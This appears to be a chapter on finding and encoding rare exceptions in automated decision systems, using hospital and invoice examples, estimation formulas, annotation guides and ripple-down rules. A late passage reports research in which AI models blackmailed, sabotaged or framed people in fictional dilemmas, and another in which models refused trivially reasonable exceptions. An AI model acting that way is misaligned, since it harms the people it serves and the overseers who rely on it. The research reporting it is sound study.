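Suppose a hospital wants a system to approve routine drug orders. Its pharmacists collect 200 recent orders that they handled as exceptions and sort them into 40 types. Twelve types appear once, eight appear twice, and the other 20 account for the remaining 172 orders.

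The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next exceptional order will be of an unlisted type is

f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

where f₁ is the number of types that appeared once and n is the number of cases. To see why, take one order out of the 200 and ask whether its type appears among the other 199. The answer is no for exactly 12 of them. If the hospital has 500 exceptional orders a month, it should expect about 30 of a type that is not on its list.

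The estimate assumes that the 200 orders are a random sample of future exceptional orders and that each is independent of the others. But one patient with a rare condition may account for five of them, which would make a rare type of exception look common. Eriksson (2026) notes in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* that butterflies tend to turn up in clusters, so independence is a more plausible assumption for days of collecting than for individual butterflies. The hospital could likewise count patients instead of orders.

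The estimate also depends on how the pharmacists sort the orders. If they file all 12 oddities under "miscellaneous", no type appears only once and the estimate falls to zero, even though the orders are the same.

Blind spots that the pharmacists share cause larger errors. Suppose that for every 200 exceptional orders they notice, they handle another 50 so automatically that they never think of them as exceptions. None of those 50 could enter the sample. Among the next 250 exceptional orders, about 62 will be of an unlisted type (12 that the pharmacists notice and 50 that they don't), which is 25% instead of 6%. Böhme similarly warns that his results hold only for inputs that the testing program can generate.

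### Estimating how many types exist

The Chao1 formula uses the types that appeared once or twice to estimate the total:

S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 40 + 12² / (2 × 8) = 40 + 9 = 49

Here S is the number of types found and f₂ is the number that appeared twice. (Böhme's version multiplies the second term by (n − 1)/n, which makes almost no difference with 200 cases.) The hospital should therefore expect at least nine more types.

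The formula gives only a minimum because its derivation assumes that all types are equally common. Suppose each type turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size. The chances that a given type appears zero, one or two times are about e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. The number of unseen types multiplied by 2f₂ therefore equals f₁² on average, which gives the formula. If some types are rarer than others, more types remain unseen than the formula predicts. There could also be any number of types so rare that a sample of 200 had practically no chance of including one.

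The formula gives a minimum only on average, and the estimate from a particular sample can be too high or too low. If five types instead of eight had appeared twice, with the other figures unchanged, the estimate would be 54. Böhme tested an image-processing library with a program that generates random inputs. After 12 hours the program had found 4,944 different paths through the code, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After a week it had found 5,392, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The first estimate was probably too high because the program changes its search as it runs, so its inputs are not a random sample.

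Exceptions that pharmacists never notice also make this estimate too low. If the 50 unnoticed orders belong to ten additional types, there are at least 59 types, but nothing in the sample could raise the estimate above 49.

### Comparing two independent lists

A team that has no sample of cases can still compare two people's lists. Suppose two pharmacists on the children's ward each write down the exceptions they know, without talking to each other. One lists 20 and the other 18, and 12 appear on both lists. The first pharmacist has therefore listed 12 of the second one's 18, or two-thirds. If she has also listed two-thirds of all the exceptions on the ward, the total is

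20 × 18 / 12 = 30

If one list has 20 exceptions, another has 18, and 12 are on both, the two lists contain 26 different exceptions (20 + 18 − 12). Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals that they catch, mark and release, estimates the total as 20 × 18 / 12 = 30, so about four exceptions are on neither list. Chapman's formula, a variant of this method, gives a total of (20 + 1)(18 + 1)/(12 + 1) − 1 = 29.7.

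The calculation assumes that the lists are independent and that every exception is equally easy to recall. Both assumptions usually fail in ways that make the estimate too low. Suppose the ward really has 40 exceptions, and each pharmacist has an 80% chance of listing each of the 20 striking ones and a 10% chance of listing each of the 20 obscure ones. On average, each lists 18 and they share 13, so the estimate is 18 × 18/13 ≈ 25. They have found 23 between them and would conclude that about two are missing, when 17 are.

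The estimate leaves out any exceptions that neither pharmacist could ever list. It also shrinks if the two compare notes first, because their lists then overlap more. With 17 exceptions in common instead of 12, the estimate would be 21.

The estimate can also be too high. An analyst who follows the usual advice and interviews people with different knowledge, such as a night pharmacist and a cancer specialist, will get lists with little overlap, which raises the estimate. This is a reason to calculate it from the lists of people who do the same work, and to use the more varied interviews to find exceptions.

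Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document. Some versions allow for defects that are harder to find, or for inspectors who differ in skill. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) cites a review in which the three most effective versions were all of this kind. They need more inspectors, however, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four as the minimum for suitable results. The early evidence was limited. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that the researchers who introduced the method to software inspection tried it on 13 review sessions for which nobody knew the true number of defects.

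### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the hospital finishes its system and tests it on 3,000 orders without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of cases.

The rule assumes that the test orders are a random sample of those the system will handle, that they are independent, and that somebody would notice every failure. The last assumption fails when none of the people checking the results know about an exception, because they will mark the system's mistakes on it as correct and the bound will be too low.

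Even a valid bound may be too weak for rare and costly cases. At the invoice firm, a bound of 0.1% allows up to ten mistakes a month on 10,000 invoices. Changes of bank details affect one invoice in 10,000, so a test of 3,000 has a 74% chance of including none. The system could then get a perfect score even if it mishandles every such change.

For driving, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses the example of one critical mishap per 100 million miles and recommends testing for three to ten times that distance. Ten times is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Strictly, the bound also applies only to the version tested, so a major change to the software would weaken it.

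### When new types keep appearing

Koopman uses two imaginary cars to show why even a billion miles of testing might not be enough. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, or about 1,000 times during the test.

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each type occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Types that appear in the test | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
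| Miles between surprises after fixing those types | None left, with luck | 1.01 million |

The second car has a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises, meaning a large share of the risk comes from a huge number of types of surprise, each very rare. Its engineers could fix about 1,000 problems and make the car only 1% safer.

The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish the two cars. In the first car's test, hardly any type of surprise appears just once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second car's test, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their type, so the estimate is about 99%. A team can therefore tell which situation it is in if it records the type of each surprise, but not if it only counts the bugs it has fixed.

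With a milder tail, it is harder to tell. Chao1 assumes that discovery will eventually level off. Eriksson also considers a power-law tail, in which new types keep appearing at a slowly falling rate, with no upper limit. If the team collects r times as many further cases as it already has, the expected number of new types is

S × ((1 + r)^α − 1), where α = f₁ / S

For the hospital, α is 12/40, or 0.3. The two assumptions lead to these predictions:

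| Further exceptional orders | New types if the total is 49 | New types with a power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,800 | 9 | 40 |
| 19,800 | 9 | 119 |

After another 200 orders, the two predictions would differ by only two, too little for the hospital to tell which was right. After 1,800, the difference would be obvious. The hospital can also track the share of types that have appeared only once. If the total number of types is limited, this share falls towards zero as the collection grows, while under a power law it stays roughly constant. The butterfly collector Alexander Corbet, whose catches in Malaya in the 1940s prompted much of this research, noticed that the share seemed constant in his data.

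Nobody knows how heavy the tail of rare cases is for most jobs. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his 2018 slides, but he now expects that developers won't solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future, partly because the world keeps changing. Work with a narrower range of inputs may have a lighter tail, although pathology laboratories that recorded their exceptions as rules kept adding new rules for years.

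A heavy tail also undermines the plan behind ISO 21448. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that discovering enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios might cost too much, even if a car handles all the known ones well. A team in that position gains little by lengthening its list and would do better to help the system recognise an unfamiliar case and pass it to a person, as robotaxi companies do with remote assistants. Recognising these cases is also difficult, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in them, as Koopman points out.

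## Writing exceptions down and building them into data, instructions and tests

By now the invoice firm's exceptions are scattered across interview transcripts, spreadsheets and meeting minutes. Annotators and developers won't read all of that, so somebody has to write each exception down, check that the system receives the information needed to recognise it, and decide how to build it in.

### The exception record

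An exception record describes one exception under fixed headings. For fuel surcharges it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A haulier adds a fuel surcharge that its contract allows |
| Observable cue | Supplier type is "haulier", the invoice has a fuel line, the contract isn't fixed-price, and the total is 2% to 6% over the order |
| Response | Pay |
| Reason | The firm agreed to bear changes in the price of diesel |
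| Counterexample | A haulier with a fixed-price contract adds the same surcharge; reject |
| Frequency | 340 invoices a month |
| Cost of error | $10 |
| Owner | Finance manager |
| Review date | March 1, or earlier if the firm renegotiates its haulage contracts |

The trigger is the fact that makes the case an exception, and the cue is the evidence of it in the data. Multiplying frequency by cost gives $3,400 a month, which the firm can use to rank this record against the others. The owner settles disputes about the exception and decides at the review date whether it still applies.

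Experts may struggle to supply the counterexample, because they have to think of a case that looks like the exception but isn't one. *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports an interview with a data scientist who got around this while building a legal model. The data scientist asked the experts to change a case as little as possible until its label changed, and then to explain why. A clerk who does this with a haulier's invoice might delete the fuel line, raise the total to 7% or swap in the fixed-price contract, and each change would show one limit of the exception.

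Park and colleagues built this exercise into a tool, along with four other ways of justifying a label, and tested it with 100 people who explained their labels for restaurant reviews. Picking out keywords made people feel more successful but also more stressed. Most people know how to read a restaurant review, so the trial gives little evidence of how well the tool would work for accountants or nurses in their own fields.

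### Whether the cue is in the inputs

As Quinlan warned, a system can't learn to separate cases that look identical in its data. Suppose its inputs include the type of supplier but not the supplier's name or contract. It should pay 340 of the 380 monthly surcharge invoices and reject the other 40, but nothing in its inputs distinguishes the two groups. It makes the fewest errors by paying all 380, including the 40 it should reject.

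Adding the supplier's name would let the model learn to reject that one haulier's surcharges, but it would go wrong again as soon as a second haulier signed a fixed-price contract. The model needs the type of contract. If nobody can supply that, the firm can send every surcharge to a clerk or accept the mistakes. At $3 for a three-minute review, checking all 380 surcharges would cost $1,140 a month, while the 40 overpayments cost $400, so the firm should accept the overpayments until it can connect the contracts file.

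The training data also has to record the cue as it stood when the clerk made the decision. After a clerk confirms a supplier's new bank account, she updates the supplier file. If an engineer later compares old invoices with that file, the mismatch will have disappeared for the ten genuine changes in a year's 12 and will remain only for the two frauds.

Language models have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published specification for its models, points out that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, which rarely reveals the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

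An agent also needs instructions for using its data. *4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent at a bank that had access to all the relevant figures. When a manager asked why a region had met only 80% of its target, the agent recited more figures instead of identifying a cause, because nobody had specified how to trace one. Yu and Zhao propose a five-layer specification, in which one layer lists the data the agent can use and another lists what it must not do. They piloted it at a commercial bank but report only preliminary observations.

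### Routes into the system

A record can enter the system in several ways, and most records need more than one:

| Route | When it suits | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in code | The cue is clear and the response never varies | Hold any invoice whose bank account differs from the supplier file |
| Clause and examples in the labelling guide | People have to recognise the exception when they label data | What counts as a fuel line |
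| Extra training examples | The cue is in the data but hard to put into words | Telling a real delivery ticket from a doubtful one in a scan |
| Prompt instruction | A language model has to interpret the case | Read the contract and decide whether it allows the charge |
| Test | Always, alongside whichever other route the firm uses | The system must pay a haulier that is 4% over |
| Escalation | There is no agreed answer, the cue is missing, or a mistake costs more than a review | A 7% surcharge in a month when diesel prices jump |

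In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest choosing among such routes by asking whether the requirement is written down, whether it can change while the system is working, and whether the system must always obey it or has discretion. A strict requirement needs a mechanism to enforce it, while a flexible one can serve as guidance. The questions help the invoice firm because clerks tend to state both kinds in the same tone of voice.

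Code applies a rule every time, whereas a language model follows rules less reliably as the prompt gets longer. But someone has to decide the order in which the coded rules run. For example, a haulier's invoice may have both a surcharge and a new bank account. The surcharge rule would pay it and the bank account rule would hold it, so the bank account rule has to run first.

*How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens project that combined code with a prompt so that an agent could draw useful charts from engineering simulations, a job that had depended on a few specialists. The researchers interviewed two experts for 60 to 90 minutes each. An expert in the simulation software supplied if-then rules, such as checking first whether a simulation had settled on a stable answer, and the researchers wrote these in Python. A chart designer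 supplied design principles, which they put in the prompt. In early tests, code alone produced charts that offered little insight, and a language model alone produced charts that didn't suit the field.

Twelve people rated charts from the finished agent and from a simpler system that had example code and manuals but not the experts' rules. On a scale from 0 to 3, the agent averaged 2.60 and the simpler system 0.85. The difference was largest for a chart of electric motor designs (3.00 against 0.42), where the simpler system plotted 14 quantities on one axis and flattened them into a useless line. It was smallest for a chart of car batteries (2.00 against 1.17).

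These ratings don't separate the effect of the code from that of the prompt. The two kinds of knowledge were also less distinct than the paper suggests. One of the designer's "principles" was to use dashed lines for results that hadn't settled, which a programmer could easily write as a rule. The project is good evidence that two short interviews can improve a system a great deal, but the experts' advice concerned common charts, and the project didn't test rare exceptions.

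### Giving rare cases more weight

If the firm trains on examples, it may have too few examples of a rare exception to affect the model. Developers can give those examples extra weight, so that a mistake on one counts as several. Whether this harms performance on ordinary cases depends on how well the cue distinguishes them from the exception.

Suppose the system's data don't show which orders the firm has already paid for. The only sign of a re-sent invoice is then that the supplier has billed the same amount before. Each month, 190 invoices show this sign, of which 19 are re-sent and 171 are legitimate, such as the cleaners' fixed monthly bill. A system trained on unweighted examples learns that such an invoice has a 10% chance of being re-sent, so it pays them all.

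If q is the true share of cases that the system should hold, and each of those examples has weight w, the system's estimate becomes

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With q = 0.1 and w = 10, the estimate is 1/1.9, or 53%. The system now holds all 190 invoices. It catches the 19 re-sent ones, which saves $7,600, but it also delays 171 legitimate payments. If each delay costs $10, the delays cost $1,710 in total, so the weighting is worthwhile.

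With the same figures, the right weight w is 40, the ratio of the two costs. Holding an invoice is cheaper when q × $400 is more than (1 − q) × $10, and the weighted system holds an invoice when wq is more than 1 − q. These two conditions are the same when w is 40.

Weighting adds no information. With a list of paid orders, the system could catch all 19 without delaying anyone. Weighting also magnifies any coincidences among the few examples. Clerks can help by writing examples that keep the cue and change everything else. Finally, weighting distorts the system's probabilities. The system gives 53% where the real chance is 10%, so developers have to convert the probabilities back before using them to decide what a person should review.

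### When to pass a case to a person

Let p be the chance that the system would handle a case wrongly, c the cost of that mistake, and r the cost of a human review. If the system decides, the expected cost is p × c. If a clerk decides, and is always right, the cost is r. The firm should therefore escalate when

p × c > r, or p > r / c

With a review cost of $3, the thresholds are:

| Exception | Cost per error | Escalate if the chance of error is above |
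|---|---|---|
| Fuel surcharge | $10 | 30% |
| Steel billed by actual weight | $25 | 12% |
| Re-sent invoice | $400 | 0.75% |
| Changed bank details | $20,000 | 0.015% |

A single confidence threshold for every invoice, such as 90%, would send the clerks too many surcharges and too few of the expensive cases.

Clerks also make mistakes. If they get a share h of such cases wrong, escalating a case costs r + h × c, and the threshold rises to r/c + h. For re-sent invoices, a clerk who misses 1% of them raises the threshold from 0.75% to 1.75%.

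No test could support the last row of the table. By the rule of three, the firm would need 20,000 invoices with changed bank details, and no errors on them, to establish an error rate below 0.015%, but it gets only 12 such invoices a year. The firm should write a rule in code that always sends these invoices to a clerk, regardless of the system's confidence.

Escalation should be scored separately. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting how often a system rightly declines to answer when a field is ambiguous. The firm should also count needless escalations. If the system escalates 40 of the 50 invoices that need a person and 200 of the other 9,950, it catches 80% of the invoices it should, but five out of six escalations are unnecessary.

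### Revising the labelling guide

Clauses that seem clear to their author may be unclear to annotators. The usual check is to have two people label the same hard cases independently. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot examples to expose missing rules before the real labelling began. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) also uses a pilot to test the guide, not to produce usable data.

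The simple rate of agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each of two annotators marks 90 of 100 invoices "pay" and the other ten "reject", and they agree on 86. They would agree on 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so kappa is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. They agree on "reject" for only three invoices. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends a kappa of at least 0.8 and says that two rounds of labelling, with a revision in between, are usually enough.

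*NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data* measured what a guide can achieve. Three experts judged the quality of recordings that people with Parkinson's disease might make at home for a remote assessment. They first worked without a guide on 50 videos for each task, then with a structured guide on new ones:

| Task in the video | Kappa without the guide | Kappa with the guide |
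|---|---|---|
| Finger-tapping | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Smiling | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Speaking | 0.64 | 0.90 |

This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. All three experts agreed on 47.8% of the finger-tapping videos without the guide and 89.9% with it. The second set of videos may have been easier, but that probably doesn't explain such large gains on all three tasks. Annotators can still agree on a wrong label if the guide omits an exception.

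Average results can also improve while the results for one clause get worse. In *RoBuster*, annotators marked passages about possible bias in reports of physiotherapy trials. Average agreement rose from 10.87% to 28.01% after the researchers added visual summaries of the rules, but on one question it fell from 50.28% to 44%, and on another from 5.42% to zero. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a language model as the annotator. Revising the guide cut one type of error from seven cases to one but introduced a new error elsewhere. Whoever adds a clause should therefore relabel some old cases as well as new ones, much as the MYCIN team re-ran old cases after adding a rule.

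People who helped to clarify a guide are poor judges of whether it is now clear. *TaPaD*, a set of labelled images of tactile paving, warns that its scores after the main annotator had explained the guide are not independent evidence that others could reproduce the labels. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) took a sounder approach, in which two newly recruited people tested the revised guide and then labelled all 981 listings independently. Agreement improved on 12 of 13 features, but an adjudicator still had to look at 873 listings because the two had disagreed, expressed doubt, or departed from the earlier labels.

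Adjudication takes less effort if someone first sorts the disputes by consequence. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, experts answered 500 questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and agreed on 65.2%. An adjudicator settled another 143, of which 56 were equivalent answers and 52 were differences that didn't matter clinically. Only 12 could have changed a patient's care, and those are the ones worth a new clause.

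When one annotator answered and the other abstained, *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) had the adjudicator check the lone answer instead of accepting it by default. This matters for exceptions because the annotator who abstained may have noticed something odd about the case.

### Disagreement worth keeping

Annotators still disagree on some cases even with a good guide. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) separates disagreement caused by imprecise instructions, which a clearer guide can fix, from disagreement caused by real ambiguity in the material. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* divides the causes further into annotator mistakes, unclear evidence, an unclear set of labels, and documents that contradict themselves.

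If a digit on a scanned invoice could be a 3 or an 8, a written rule can't determine which it is. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* says the correct label is then "ambiguous" or the set of possible values, not one invented value. If an adjudicator picks 8, the system learns to guess, and a test that uses that label will mark the system wrong for asking which digit it is.

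The 7% surcharge is different because the finance manager can settle it. Until she does, the label should be "escalate". After that, all the annotators should use her answer, since the firm must either pay the invoice or not.

It can be hard to tell whether the remaining disagreement is real or comes from an unclear guide. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* had five people label each item with the revised guide, and treated the remaining differences as real. Its evidence is that all five labels differed on only about 1% of items. That doesn't rule out an unclear guide, because an unclear clause tends to split people into two groups. If three annotators count a "delivery adjustment" as a fuel line and two don't, the item won't get five different labels.

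This is another reason to keep every annotator's original label next to the final one. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) recommends doing so, and also recording whether a blank means "no" or "didn't answer". It describes low agreement as an observation rather than a diagnosis, so someone still has to find the cause.

### From expert judgement to written criteria

A firm with more cases than its experts can label may want a program to apply their criteria. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) built such programs to judge how AI models report the news. They showed senior experts real answers from AI models and asked what led to each judgement, using methods adapted from cognitive task analysis. A small group turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts then labelled answers by those standards, and developers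 refined an automated judge until it reproduced the labels. The developers used a language model only for steps that required judgement and wrote code for the rest, such as adding up scores.

The standards for the quality of cited sources require labelling each source as one of six types (such as scholarly or commercial) and recording whether a state controls the outlet. Two experts who hadn't written the standards applied them to new examples. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.83 for type and 0.69 for state control. State-controlled outlets were rare in the test, so the second figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.52 to 0.83. The researchers advise including extra examples of rare categories when measuring agreement.

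They also asked two coding agents to devise their own way of judging sources, without the experts' standards or labels:

| Agreement with experts | With expert standards | Codex alone | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ranking sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Ranking whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that encoding the experts' reasoning explains the difference in results. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the developers had also tuned their judge repeatedly on expert labels, while the agents had no labels and only one round of revision. The agents also couldn't have known that this panel counted all commercial content as bad. But that disadvantage is realistic, since a capable outsider can't work out an office exception from the documents. Even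 with the standards, agreement on whole answers was modest.

When experts still disagreed for good reasons, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism", the researchers consulted a larger group and then took a majority vote. They acknowledge that the vote hides ambiguity that may matter, and plan to label it in future work. The invoice firm would do better to escalate such cases from the start.

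### Tests for each exception

Every record should come with tests of its own, whatever route it takes. For fuel surcharges, six invoices would cover the main boundaries:

| Test invoice | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Haulier, fuel line, 4% over | Pay |
| Haulier, fuel line, 5.9% over | Pay |
| Haulier, fuel line, 7% over | Escalate |
| Haulier with a fixed-price contract, fuel line, 4% over | Reject |
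| Landscaper, fuel line, 4% over | Reject |
| Haulier, fuel line, new bank account, 4% over | Hold and phone |

The firm should report the result for each record separately, since an overall score hides rare failures. It also has to keep the test invoices out of the training data, or the system may pass by memorising them.

OpenAI tests its Model Spec in much the same way. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 important clauses. Each conversation comes with a note on what counts as compliance. In one example, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Only a single haiku passes. To check the notes, the team wrote compliant and non-compliant answers, had people label them, and confirmed that an automated grader using the note gave the same verdicts. A mismatch could mean a fault in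 the note, the grader or the human label.

GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking these totals too seriously, because they don't reflect how often each situation occurs or how much it matters. Two or three easy conversations also can't show exactly where a clause stops applying. Six or more tests per record is feasible for an invoice firm with a few dozen records.

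### Rules, precedents and purposes

Builders can tell a system about exceptions by listing them, by giving it decided cases as precedents, or by explaining what the rule is for. The difference shows when a case arrives that nobody listed. Take the port strike again, and suppose that a storage charge brings one supplier's invoice to 5% over the order:

| What the system has | What it can do with the storage charge |
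|---|---|
| A list: "Pay hauliers' fuel surcharges up to 6%" | Reject it, because storage isn't on the list |
| Precedents: the firm paid a haulier 4% over and rejected a stationer 4% over | Decide which of the two it resembles more |
| A purpose: "The limit stops suppliers charging more than we agreed to pay" | Check whether the contract makes the firm pay for storage |

The purpose helps most here, if the system can read the contract. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a dishonest supplier can write a persuasive explanation for an extra charge, whereas an explanation wouldn't change the result of a rule in code.

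*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good judgement over strict rules and tries to explain the purpose of the rules it does set. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder to talk a model out of. But it warns that a model may learn the wrong lesson from an unexplained rule. A model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't serve the person, may conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

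They still favour firm rules in three situations: when mistakes would do serious harm, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, and when flexibility would encourage manipulation. Changed bank details meet all three conditions. An explanation would do more good than a firm rule for fuel surcharges, which meet none of the conditions very strongly.

OpenAI's Model Spec mixes the three approaches more evenly. It has hard rules that no user can override, defaults that users can change, lists of considerations for grey areas, and a few examples of borderline cases, usually with a good answer and a bad one. OpenAI compares this to a written constitution with case law. OpenAI argues that even a very capable model would need explicit rules, because intelligence doesn't determine which values should win a conflict, and because people need a text they can debate and correct. Zhang and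 colleagues found conflicts between the Model Spec's principles, which support the case for precedents, since a decided example can show which principle prevails.

Anthropic tested part of its view in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which used fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

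The more telling result came from a dataset that didn't resemble the test, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave thoughtful answers in line with the constitution. This worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on it did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

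This is good evidence that reasons carry over to unlisted cases better than correct actions alone. But it comes from the company whose approach it supports, and the answers with reasons may have been better in other ways. It also concerns general ethics, which a model already knows a lot about from earlier training. A model has much less background knowledge to help it apply the reason for a local exception.

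In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 303 Americans and 13 language models whether to make exceptions to ten everyday policies. In one case, a friend who wants flour for a birthday cake says not to spend more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. Of the people, 92.3% would buy it, while the models nearly always refused. People were less willing to make an exception when the case was further outside the limit. Most would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6% would refuse one 15 miles outside it.

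The researchers then trained two of the models on people's answers, either as a plain yes or no or with the person's explanation. They measured the average gap between the model's refusal rate and people's, in percentage points:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations, tested on other policies | 23.6 | 15.8 |

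Explanations helped GPT-4o far more than plain answers, although it received only 50 explanations for each policy and 303 plain answers. Gemini did slightly better with plain answers, and what it learned from them also carried over to policies it hadn't trained on. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that a larger number of plain answers can make up for the lack of explanations. A firm rarely has 303 examples of a rare exception, so it has more reason to record the explanation for each one.

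Their measure is loose, because a model that approved 60% of requests at random would match a group in which 60% of people approved. The participants were members of the public, and an experienced clerk may have good reasons to be stricter. Neither experiment tested whether a model given the reason for one of a firm's exceptions can handle the firm's next exception. Until someone tests this, the firm has reason to give the system the rule, the decided cases and the purpose together, and to have a clerk check its answers on anything the records don't cover.

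## Collecting exceptions before launch or during use

The main objection to eliciting exceptions before launch is that, if a clerk is going to check the system's answers anyway, the firm could collect exceptions from her corrections and skip most of the interviews. Experts can seldom list their exceptions, but they usually recognise one when they see it mishandled, as McDermott found with R1. On this view, a team that spends months on interviews gets an incomplete list padded with guesses, and would learn more by launching early and fixing what goes wrong.

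### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen, who argued that experts' reasons hold only in the context where they give them, built a method on that idea. Preston, Compton and colleagues, in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, describe how it works:

1. Start with an almost empty system, perhaps a single default answer.
2. Run it on real cases while an expert checks the answers.
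3. When an answer is wrong, the expert gives the right one and picks out the features of the case that justify it.
4. The software attaches these features and the new answer as an exception to the rule that fired. The new rule applies only when the old one fires and the new conditions also hold.
5. The software stores the case that prompted the correction, known as a cornerstone case.
6. Before accepting a rule, the software checks it against stored cases. If the rule would change the answer to one of them, the expert has to add a condition that separates the two cases.

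Suppose the invoice firm starts with its written rule and two stored invoices from a stationer, one that was 1% over its order and paid, and one that was 4% over and rejected. Three corrections follow:

| Invoice | System's answer | Clerk's answer | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: haulier, fuel line, 4% over | Reject | Pay | Exception to "reject the rest": if the supplier is a haulier and there is a fuel line, pay |
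| B: haulier with a fixed-price contract, fuel line, 4% over | Pay | Reject | Exception to the rule from A: if the contract is fixed-price, reject |
| C: haulier, fuel line, new bank account, 5% over | Pay | Hold and phone | Exception to the rule from A: if the account differs from the supplier file, hold |

For invoice A, the clerk has to say how the haulier differs from the stationer, because the stationer's invoice was rejected. For invoice B, the software shows her invoice A, and she points to the contract. Nobody has to plan an exception to an exception or work out where it belongs in the rules.

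The check can miss a wrong reason. If the clerk is in a hurry with invoice C, she might pick "more than 4.5% over" instead of the new bank account, and the software would accept it because it is true of C and false of A. Preston and colleagues acknowledge that the check protects only the stored cases. The rule from A also has no upper limit, so the system will pay a haulier that is 20% over until somebody objects.

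Even the correct rule from C covers only hauliers' surcharges, because it is attached to the rule from A. If the stationer sends an invoice that matches its order but lists a new bank account, the system pays it. In a later version of the method, the expert can put a rule at the top, where it applies to every case. Preston and colleagues say where the rule goes matters little in practice, because another case of the same type will soon turn up and prompt a second correction. That is reasonable when an expert reads the answers before anyone acts on them, but at the invoice firm the second case could cost $100,000.

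The method still requires preparation. The clerk can choose only from features in the data, so someone has to find out beforehand that the software needs the contract type and the account on file.

### Results from pathology laboratories

PEIRS was the first system in routine use. It wrote comments on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995, and pathologists checked its comments. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, a trainee pathologist built about 200 of its roughly 2,000 rules before launch and the rest during use.

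*Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters, Edwards and Lavers, 2006) describes a laboratory that used a commercial successor. Over 29 months, the laboratory interpreted 6 million cases and added more than 16,000 rules, or roughly one for every 375 cases. Each rule took an average of 77 seconds to add, for a total of about 340 hours of experts' time, or 12 hours a month. Eventually, fewer than 1.5% of reports needed editing.

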